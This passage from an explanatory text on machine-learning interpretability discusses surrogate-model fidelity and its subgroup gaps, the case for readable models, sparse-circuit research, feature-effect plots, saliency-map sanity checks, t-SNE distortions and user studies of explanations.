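The surrogates were more accurate than the ordinary trees on every task, but the difference for promoters could be due to chance. For promoters, the surrogate also classified the DNA correctly more often than it agreed with the network, which shows that accuracy and fidelity are different measures.

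TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it generates many inputs unlike the real data and may waste queries on kinds of people who don't exist. Bastani and colleagues instead model the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and draw inputs from those, which preserves some of the links between features. Their trees copied the model better than those from a standard tree-growing program in all twelve comparisons, though often by a small margin. How well a tree can copy a model also depends on the model. For pupils' grades, on a scale of 0 to 20, the tree's predictions typically differed from a random forest's by about 0.6 points and from a neural network's by about 2.

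One model can have many surrogates. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten decision trees from the same diabetes model, using 20,000 generated inputs per question. On average, only 67% of the questions matched between two trees, compared with 25% for an older method.

Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a tree learns from a language model that reads reports and chooses a response. Each rule starts with few conditions and gains another when the language model contradicts it. The tree acts alone only where the language model has confirmed a rule in more than one episode, and passes other cases to the language model. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses a small set of simple local models as the surrogate instead of a tree. It defines fidelity as an error, so lower is better, and readers need to check which definition a fidelity figure uses.

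All these methods have to balance fidelity against size. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses this as minimising the sum of two terms:

disagreement with the model + λ × complexity of the surrogate

A higher λ gives a smaller surrogate. With a low λ, the surrogate may copy the model almost perfectly but have so many questions, perhaps 500, that it also needs explaining.

### What average fidelity hides

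Suppose a bank tests its surrogate on 10,000 past applications, and the surrogate agrees with the model on 9,700 of them. Despite this 97% fidelity, the surrogate may be unsuitable for writing refusal letters, because 240 of the 300 disagreements are in a group of 400 applicants who recently moved to the country.

| Applicants | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently moved to the country | 400 | 240 | 40% |
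| Everyone else | 9,600 | 60 | 99.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |

With only two possible decisions, a coin toss would match the model about half the time, and the surrogate does worse than that for newcomers. This has little effect on the average because newcomers are only 4% of applicants. Even if the surrogate disagreed with the model on all 400 of them, its overall fidelity would still be 95.4%.

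Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four real datasets. The largest were in data on law students, where a neural network predicted who would pass the bar exam. For the racial group with the worst explanations, the fidelity of two kinds of global surrogate was 11.5 and 13.5 percentage points below average, and LIME's was 21.4 points below. In the other three datasets, the gap for the global surrogates was at most 1.5 points. The law data had five groups and the others only two, and a small group can be further from the average because it contributes little to it. Training surrogate trees on equal numbers from each group didn't reliably close the gaps.

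These gaps can mislead an auditor who uses a surrogate to look for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' refusal rates by the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Suppose the surrogate refuses 30% of newcomers and 20% of everyone else, while the real model refuses 22% and 20%. The surrogate overstates the rate for newcomers by 8 points, so it shows a difference of 10 points when the real difference is 2. Errors in the other direction could make a discriminatory model look fair.

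A local surrogate can be least faithful near the input it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, took 50 inputs about which a neural network was almost undecided and fitted a simple surrogate to random variations of each. The average squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities was 0.0536 over all the test variations but 0.1094 among those closest to the original input. Only about 4% of the variations were that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. The surrogates' error was 74% lower than that of a constant guess overall, but only 26% lower close to the input. Undecided inputs are a hard case because the network's output can change quickly around them.

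Burger also varied how the software generated the inputs it used to explain 250 records from a census dataset. The surrogates' coefficients changed much more than their disagreement with the model did. Two surrogates can therefore fit the model about equally well but explain its outputs differently.

In the earlier example with duplicate features, model 5B is a surrogate for 5A with 100% fidelity, yet using 5B to explain 5A's refusals gives the wrong reason for every one.

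Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sees this mistake in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial model that estimates whether someone will be arrested after release. American courts use it in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The linear model therefore couldn't establish which features COMPAS uses. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a model can disadvantage a group without using race.

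### Inputs that the test leaves out

Overall fidelity is an average over groups, weighted by how many test records each group has. A group with no test records has a weight of zero, so the surrogate could disagree with the original model about every member without lowering the figure. If the bank tested its surrogate only on people over 25 and then began lending to students, the 97% would not measure the surrogate's fidelity for the students or for inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger.

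Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified models on new kinds of input. They trained small language models to predict which bracket closes next in sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}. They then simplified the internal numbers that determine which earlier brackets a model uses, reducing them from 32 dimensions to as few as 4. The simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often disagreed with them on new arrangements, where the originals were still almost perfect.

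Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced a model to use only one earlier bracket at a time, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. Larger models trained to complete Java code showed similar gaps between the simplified and original versions when tested on other programming languages.

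*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason for such losses. Methods that keep the largest patterns can discard a small one that the model needs. The researchers trained a network to recognise an easy feature and a hard one, then kept only the directions in which its internal numbers varied most. With two directions, the network still recognised the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four.

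These experiments simplified the internals of networks rather than training surrogate trees, but a tree with 15 questions must also leave out some of what the original model does. Its builder can test it on unusual inputs, though only on those that someone thinks of.

### Models that are simple from the start

If the model that makes the decisions is readable, it is its own explanation, so fidelity is 100% for every group and input. Using a readable model also avoids much of the difficulty in Günther and colleagues' theorems, under which local explanations are informative only about fairly simple functions. For tabular data, the main readable models are sparse decision trees, rule lists and additive models.

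A sparse decision tree has few questions. A program can grow one as described above, using the true outcomes as labels. However, choosing one question at a time can miss good trees. If people tend to default when exactly one of two conditions holds, neither condition may predict default by itself, so a program that looks only one step ahead will ask about neither. Newer programs compare whole trees, looking for the lowest value of

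share of wrong predictions + λ × number of final groups

With λ = 0.01, an extra final group has to prevent at least one error per hundred records. There are far too many trees to try one by one, so the program rules out many at once by showing that no way of completing a partial tree could beat the best tree found so far.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules applied in order. For example: if the applicant has more than two missed payments, refuse; otherwise, if income is below £15,000 and debts are above £10,000, refuse; otherwise, lend. The order matters because the income rule applies only to people with two missed payments or fewer. A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) collects conditions that occur often enough in the data and searches the possible lists, with a penalty for each extra rule. "Certifiably" means it can prove that no other list of those conditions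 scores better.

An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

score = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(missed payments) + …

Each f can be a curve, so the bank can print the whole model as one chart per feature. A common way to fit the model is to start with flat curves and adjust each in turn to reduce the errors the others leave. The pupils' formula is an additive model with a single straight line.

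Additive models can't represent joint effects. If the four types of applicant are equally common, the additive model closest to f = 2A + B + 2AB is 3A + 2B − 0.5, which is wrong by half a point for everyone. Some versions add a few functions of two features, which a reader can view as heatmaps. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models, which are themselves opaque, to choose the feature pairs.

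Readable models don't solve the problem of overlapping features. The formula 15A − 10B from earlier is easy to read, but it reliably describes only the calculation, not the borrowers.

### The case for replacing black boxes

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand and stop trying to explain black boxes, which they can't. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same as the black box, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it.

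A bank can partly avoid this by running both the surrogate and the real model on each applicant and withholding the explanation when they disagree. But the two can reach the same decision for different reasons, as 5A and 5B do. Rudin's argument applies best to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. Answering "would the bank have lent if the applicant had £5,000 more income?" takes only a second run of the model, and the answer can be perfectly accurate without reproducing the rest of the model's behaviour.

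Some of Rudin's other objections concern how people use a model. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see immediately in a readable model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A model with two or three features would leave far fewer chances for mistakes.

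It is hard to charge for a rule that fits on a card, so companies have a reason to avoid such models. Rudin sees policy as the only solution.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) answers that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Patients rely on doctors' explanations, which often don't match the mental process that led to the diagnosis. If an approximate explanation helps a doctor predict how the output would change with the patient's data, the doctor has some understanding of the model. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists using a model with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the model alone. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of adding a radiologist.

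*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* adds that a local explanation can reveal details that a global one misses, and calls for systematically validating such methods instead of going back to rule-based models.

Some systems have no interpretable alternative. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but say in *Position* that nobody knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design. The disagreement is therefore mostly about tables of loan, medical or criminal records, where both kinds of model are available.

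### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that more readable models are always less accurate, particularly for tables with meaningful features. A widely reproduced chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, is not based on data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these brought much larger improvements.

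Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules, built by CORELS from age and number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it is only weak evidence against complex models in general, because COMPAS may be a poor one. The stronger evidence is that standard machine-learning methods also do no better than readable ones on this task.

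Craven and Shavlik's results suggest the opposite. Their networks were between 3.0 and 13.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary decision trees, but the biggest gap came from a dataset of only 303 heart patients, and tree-growing programs have improved since. The earlier example of pupils' grades isn't a fair test either, because the network used all the features and the readable formula used only one.

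Opaque models for tables have also improved. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studies a model trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one. Such models often beat boosted trees, which for years were the standard choice for accuracy. This raises the standard that readable models have to meet, but because boosted trees are also unreadable, the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Readable models are benefiting from similar methods. *MotherTree* (2026) improves the training of single decision trees by first learning from synthetic data.

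The loss of accuracy probably differs from one dataset to the next, so an organisation has to measure it on its own data. In the heart-disease example, replacing the network with TREPAN's tree would have caused about 27 more errors per thousand patients. A hospital might reject the tree because of those extra errors, while a bank might accept a similar loss of accuracy so that its refusal letters are always true. Both would need to train a good readable model before deciding, and Rudin complains that many researchers no longer try to train one.

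### Smaller networks are not automatically readable

Engineers often shrink neural networks to reduce the computing power they need. Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little. Distillation trains a small network to copy a large one's outputs, as when training a surrogate. Whether people can understand the result depends on the type of model as well as its size. A network with a billion weights still has 100 million after pruning removes 90% of them. Even in the small network for pupils' grades, a single weight had no meaning by itself.

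Shrinking a network can also change its behaviour in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Balagopalan and colleagues cite earlier research in which compressed models kept their average accuracy but made disproportionately many errors on a small subset of examples.

Researchers can also prune a network to find out how it does one particular task. They remove everything the task doesn't need and study what remains, which they call a circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that earlier attempts with ordinary language models gave circuits too large for people to interpret directly. An ordinary network spreads each calculation over many neurons and uses each neuron for many purposes, so pruning it after training makes it smaller but leaves its calculations entangled.

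### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent models' calculations from becoming tangled during training. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a calculation across the network.

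They compared these models with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They switched off the neurons outside the circuit by fixing them at their average activity. The circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

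The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron near the start of the network responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This circuit could do the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. Across the tasks, removing only the relevant circuit severely damaged performance.

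Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list should weaken this average and make the model close a nested list too early, and it did. An extra opening bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how a model behaves on unusual inputs is better evidence of understanding than high fidelity on familiar ones.

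*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such transformers had an interpretable role of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to build or fully interpret the most capable models this way. They chose three simple-looking tasks to study closely, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. Some circuits still contained neurons with several roles. A bigger sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also accept that some abilities may have no simple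 description.

A sparse model may still help to explain an ordinary one. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal signals and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. Used this way, the sparse model is a kind of surrogate that has to match the original's internal steps as well as its outputs, a much stricter requirement than fidelity.

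### Simplicity as a security measure

The National Cyber Security Centre recommends simpler models for security reasons. It advises developers to try a range of models, starting with classical, highly interpretable techniques where possible, and to use a neural network only if the project's requirements justify it. It also advises those who need a neural network to consider pruning it.

The National Cyber Security Centre gives three reasons for avoiding a model with more capacity than its data require. Such a model is more likely to memorise training data, which an attacker might extract. It gives attackers extra room to hide malware. And if the training data don't cover all possible inputs, the model will behave unreliably on more of them.

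These arguments support small models, but not specifically readable ones. A pruned network may memorise less and still be impossible to follow. The argument for readability is the Centre's point, mentioned earlier, that security staff need to be able to explain a model's behaviour. A short rule list is both small and readable.

The guidance also mentions that a model too simple for its task performs badly, that pruning can reduce performance, and that researchers have mostly studied pruning in academic settings. Some of these researchers prune networks to remove backdoors rather than to make the networks readable.

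Simplicity can also conflict with another part of the same guidance, which warns that detailed knowledge of a model helps attackers. If a bank publishes its three lending rules, applicants can see what to change about their finances, but also what to falsify. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection, because an outsider who can query it often enough can train a copy in the same way as a surrogate. The Centre suggests giving each type of user only as much detail as they need. The bank's engineers might see every rule, for example, and a refused applicant only those that led to the refusal.

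## Pictures of a model's behaviour

The bank can show an additive model in full by drawing one curve for each feature. It can draw similar curves for a model made of a thousand decision trees, but these only summarise the model, and their meaning depends on how the analyst calculated them.

### Partial dependence plots

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To draw one for income, an analyst follows three steps.

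1. Set income to £10,000 in every record and leave the other features as they are.
2. Run the model on the changed records and average the outputs.
3. Repeat this for £15,000, £20,000 and so on, and join the averages with a line.

For a feature set to the value x in n records, the height of the curve is

PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, the other features of record i)

In the bank's small model, f = 2A + B + 2AB, with all four types of applicant equally common, the curve for a missed payment rises from 0.5 at A = 0 to 3.5 at A = 1. The value 3.5 also appeared in the SHAP calculation, as the expected output when only A is known. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features the same way the curve does.

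For each income, the curve shows the model's average output if everyone had that income and kept their other features. People often misread it as a comparison between poor and rich applicants, who differ in many other ways, or as a forecast of what a pay rise would do. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against using these plots for causal questions, for highly correlated features, or for datasets too small to give a reliable average.

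### Individual curves

An average can hide large effects. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default partly from the length of the loan. As the loan gets longer, the predicted risk rises for the half of customers who have irregular incomes and falls for the other half, who have steady wages.

| Length of loan | Irregular income | Steady wage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 40% | 30% |
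| 3 years | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 years | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Extending a loan from one year to five changes every customer's predicted risk by 20 percentage points. The increases and decreases cancel out in the average, so the partial dependence curve is flat at 30% and the model seems to ignore the length of the loan.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing one line per record, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, instead of averaging across records. In the loan example, these lines form an X. The researchers demonstrated the same effect with 1,000 simulated records, in which the outcome rose or fell with one feature depending on whether another was positive. Boosted trees learned this pattern, but their partial dependence curve was nearly flat.

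They found a milder case in Boston house-price data. A random forest's average prediction for a district hardly changed with the age of its homes. The researchers shifted each district's curve of predicted price against age to start at zero, which made the differences easier to see. Some curves rose and others fell, and the gap between them reached 14% of the full range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested that home size was a reason, since the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes were large and fall where they were small.

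If all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height, the feature has no joint effects with the others in the model. A partial dependence plot can't show this. An individual curve also shows an applicant how changing one feature would change the model's output, because each point is the model's actual output for that person with only that feature changed. The curve is less useful far from the person's real value, where it may pass through inputs unlike those in the data. Goldstein and colleagues therefore mark the real value on each curve with a dot.

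### Accumulated local effects

When features are correlated, partial dependence also relies on inputs unlike those in the data. To find the height of the curve at age 20, the analyst sets everyone's age to 20, including people with thirty years of credit history.

A partial dependence curve can be badly wrong when features are strongly correlated. Apley (2016) gives an example in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, using 200 simulated records with two features, x₁ and x₂, that were nearly equal in every record. The outcome was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree predicted it well where there were data, but the partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at the low end. The curve there averaged in the tree's predictions for combinations of a low x₁ and a high x₂, which did not occur in the training data.

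The analyst could instead average the outputs only for people who really are about 20. But these people also have short credit histories, so the curve for age would include the effect of credit history. In Apley's simulation, this method gave almost the same curve for two features, although the true effect of only one was a straight line.

Apley's solution is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot.

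1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of records, such as ages 20 to 25.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model with the age set to the upper end and again with it set to the lower end, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the whole curve so that its average height is zero.

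A 22-year-old with three years of credit history is still a believable applicant at 25, so this avoids most impossible records. The subtraction removes the effect of the other feature. For the formula x₁ + x₂², each difference is (upper end + x₂²) − (lower end + x₂²), and x₂² cancels out. Apley also trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets with random noise in the outcome. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two runs of the model per record, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

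A height of zero on an ALE plot means an average output, which is easy to mistake for no effect. The curve also joins effects measured on different people. In a plot for age, the section from 20 to 25 comes from young applicants and the section from 60 to 65 from older ones, so the total rise from 20 to 65 may not apply to any applicant.

ALE curves are still averages. In the loan example, each interval contains customers whose risk rises and customers whose risk falls, so the ALE curve is flat too. Apley recommends plotting two features together when they have a strong joint effect.

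An ALE curve can be unreliable if its intervals contain few records. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, found that ALE is particularly sensitive to sample size. Drawing these curves from records the model hasn't seen is better in theory, but in their simulations the bias from using training data was negligible, and having more records mattered more. Like Cickovic and Serafino, they measured error against the true relationship in the simulated data, so their findings apply less directly to a bank explaining its own model.

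### Saliency maps

For images, the usual picture is a saliency map, or heatmap. The simplest version colours each pixel by the gradient of the model's score for a class, such as "dog". A tiny change to a bright pixel would affect the score. A dark pixel may still matter, because an important feature can have a gradient of zero.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use gradients from a later stage of the network. Many image networks contain convolutional layers, which produce a stack of grids. Each grid records how strongly the network responds to one learned pattern, perhaps fur or a wheel, at each position in the image. Grad-CAM combines the grids from the last of these layers in two steps:

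αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat at (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the class score and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of grid k in row i and column j. The weight αₖ measures how much the class score depends on that grid's pattern.

Suppose there are two grids, with weights of 2 and −1. A position where their values are 3 and 1 gets a heat of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A position with values of 1 and 4 gets 2 − 4 = −2, which the formula replaces with zero. The map is blank there even though that part of the image counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object.

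Grad-CAM maps are also coarser than they look. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, each map starts as a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretches smoothly over the whole image. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so the exact outline of a highlighted area means little.

For finer detail, the researchers multiplied the heatmap by the output of another method, guided backpropagation, and called the combination guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, which gives sharp outlines. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical, while Grad-CAM highlighted the correct animal for each.

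### The weight-randomisation test

A heatmap centred on the dog looks convincing even if it has little to do with the network's calculation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recalculated the map at each stage. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change substantially. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

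Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. The outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image is still visible even when the gradients are random.

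An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), was harsher on integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the method's inventors, replied in a note about that paper that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score exactly zero in any network, which makes any two maps look similar. The earlier version also ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell to zero.

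A heatmap can also look vivid when its scores are tiny, because the software stretches each map's values to fill the colour scale. In one set of tests, the scores added up to almost nothing once the network was randomised, but the pictures didn't show this.

### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the results of these checks. If an image contains only a digit, even a random network responds mainly to the digit, and a correct map for the trained network also highlights it. The maps for the two networks can therefore be similar even if the method works.

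They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. The method can therefore respond to what a network has learned, but this doesn't make it reliable on ordinary photographs, where it gave almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

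Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A map of random noise would get an excellent score, because it would be completely different each time. But a good map should stay partly the same, because if the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever happens in the later layers. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so part of the signal bypasses the randomised weights.

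Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients on the blurring test, but worse under randomisation. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the model's weights at all, but not which of two methods that pass is better. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the randomisation test necessary but not sufficient.

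Researchers still use the test, and the results still depend on its details. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects diseases in apple leaves. The correlation between the original and new Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.39 once the final layer was randomised. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, the correlation was 0.81 after the next block of layers was randomised, and fell to 0.32 only when the randomisation reached earlier layers. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that its maps mostly reflect basic image structure. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a milder conclusion, since the earlier layers still had their trained weights when the correlation was high, and the maps changed when those layers were randomised.

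The measure of similarity matters as well. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation, which seems a clear failure, but the brightest tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind heatmaps and finds that those for trained and random networks can differ clearly even when the heatmaps look alike. This may help researchers who design heatmap methods, but a doctor looking at a scan sees only the heatmap.

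### Maps of internal representations

Other pictures show how a network represents many inputs at once. A layer might turn each image into 512 numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Analysts project these points onto a flat chart to look for groups of similar inputs.

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions in which the points vary most and discards the rest. This can only shrink distances, so points far apart on the chart are at least as far apart in the full space, but points that look close may be separated in a discarded direction. In the earlier experiment with an easy and a hard feature, the two main directions kept the easy feature and lost the hard one.

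Another method, t-SNE, tries to preserve each point's neighbours instead of its distances. For a point i, it gives every other point j a share:

share of j = exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all other points)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points. The method chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the chart until their positions there give similar shares. UMAP, a newer method, also arranges points by their neighbours but uses different formulas.

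Three things that people naturally read from these charts can be meaningless.

- **The size of a cluster.** Because σᵢ is smaller where points are crowded together, a tight group and a loose one can come out the same size.
- **The distance between clusters.** Points in other clusters have shares close to zero whether they are far away or very far away, so the shares hardly determine how far apart to draw the clusters.
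- **The gap around a cluster.** Suppose a point's squared distance is 1 to its own group and 4 to another group, which is therefore twice as far away. Adding 100 to every squared distance leaves all the shares the same, because the extra factor cancels out. The other group is now only about 1.5% farther away than the point's own group, but t-SNE has the same shares to work from and can draw the same wide gap.

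*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE chart with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. Earlier theorems showed that t-SNE displays round, well-separated clusters when they exist. A chart without clusters is therefore some evidence that the data have no such groups, unless someone has tampered with the data. The paper describes an attack that can break up the clusters on a chart by moving a single data point, which matters to a security team looking for a separate group of poisoned images.

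*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed published work and found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters on charts that don't preserve those distances. They also often use PCA to find clusters, though t-SNE and UMAP are better suited to that.

### Pictures, scores and checks

A curve can show the direction and shape of an effect, which a single importance score can't. For example, income and age might have equal scores. Their curves could still show that predicted risk falls steadily with income but drops suddenly at age 25, which an engineer would want to investigate.

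The table can also show that a feature matters when its partial dependence curve is flat, as the curve for loan length is in the loan example. A customer with an irregular income and a five-year loan has a predicted risk of 40%. If loans of every length are equally common in both groups, interventional SHAP attributes 5 of the 10 points above the average to the length of the loan and 5 to the type of income.

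An analyst should draw some individual curves along with any average, and mark where the real records lie. Comparing the partial dependence and ALE curves also helps. If their shapes differ, the cause may be overlapping features, which can lead to the model being tested on inputs unlike the real data. The analyst should also check the scale of the vertical axis, because a curve that goes from 29.8% to 30.2% can fill a whole chart.

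A quick way to check a heatmap is to request one for a different class and see whether the map changes. Randomising the model's weights can then rule out methods whose maps don't depend on the model. The analyst can also blur the brightest region, run the model again, and compare the result with blurring a random region of the same size. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, reports that the results of such tests depend on the size of the regions and on what replaces them, so it is worth trying several versions.

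Checking whether the bright region matches an expert's outline is less informative. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a faithful map can fall outside the outline if the model relies on the surroundings. For example, if a network recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water.

A stricter check is to train a network with a known flaw and see whether the map reveals it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a marker to training images so that the network learns to rely on it. On marked images, the brightest point fell on the marker 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On unmarked images, Grad-CAM still highlighted the empty spot 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, but someone who didn't know about the marker would see only a bright patch with nothing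 in it.

To check the apparent groups in a t-SNE or UMAP chart, the analyst can repeat the projection with different settings and random seeds, then measure the distances between the groups in the original space. *DRtool* (2025) provides software for this kind of check. The software links all the original points into a network with the smallest possible total length, so the analyst can see how the groups connect without the projection's distortion.

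## Do these aids help people? The experiments

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be no use to the person reading it. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and there are several ways it might. Suppose a loan officer sees a chart of SHAP values beside every risk score. Researchers could test whether the chart helps the officer to

- predict what score the model will give the next applicant, a task known as forward simulation;
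- describe the rule that the model follows;
- notice when the model is wrong;
- make better lending decisions;
- trust the model, or feel that they understand it.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. An officer may be able to predict every score and still accept the model's mistakes, or may trust the model without understanding how it works.

To measure the effect of the chart, researchers need a comparison group that sees the model's output without it. If they instead compare officers who have both the model and the chart with officers who have neither, any improvement in decisions may come entirely from the model.

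Experiments with people are fairly rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explaining models, published at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These figures are approximate, because a language model classified the papers and agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 sampled answers.

### Simple and complex models of flat prices

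*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common belief that people work better with a model if it is small and they can see inside it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats with help from a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used flats in New York. Four groups of about 250 people had a model with either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. They saw either the model's formula or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

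Everyone practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output (forward simulation). However, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary flats, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

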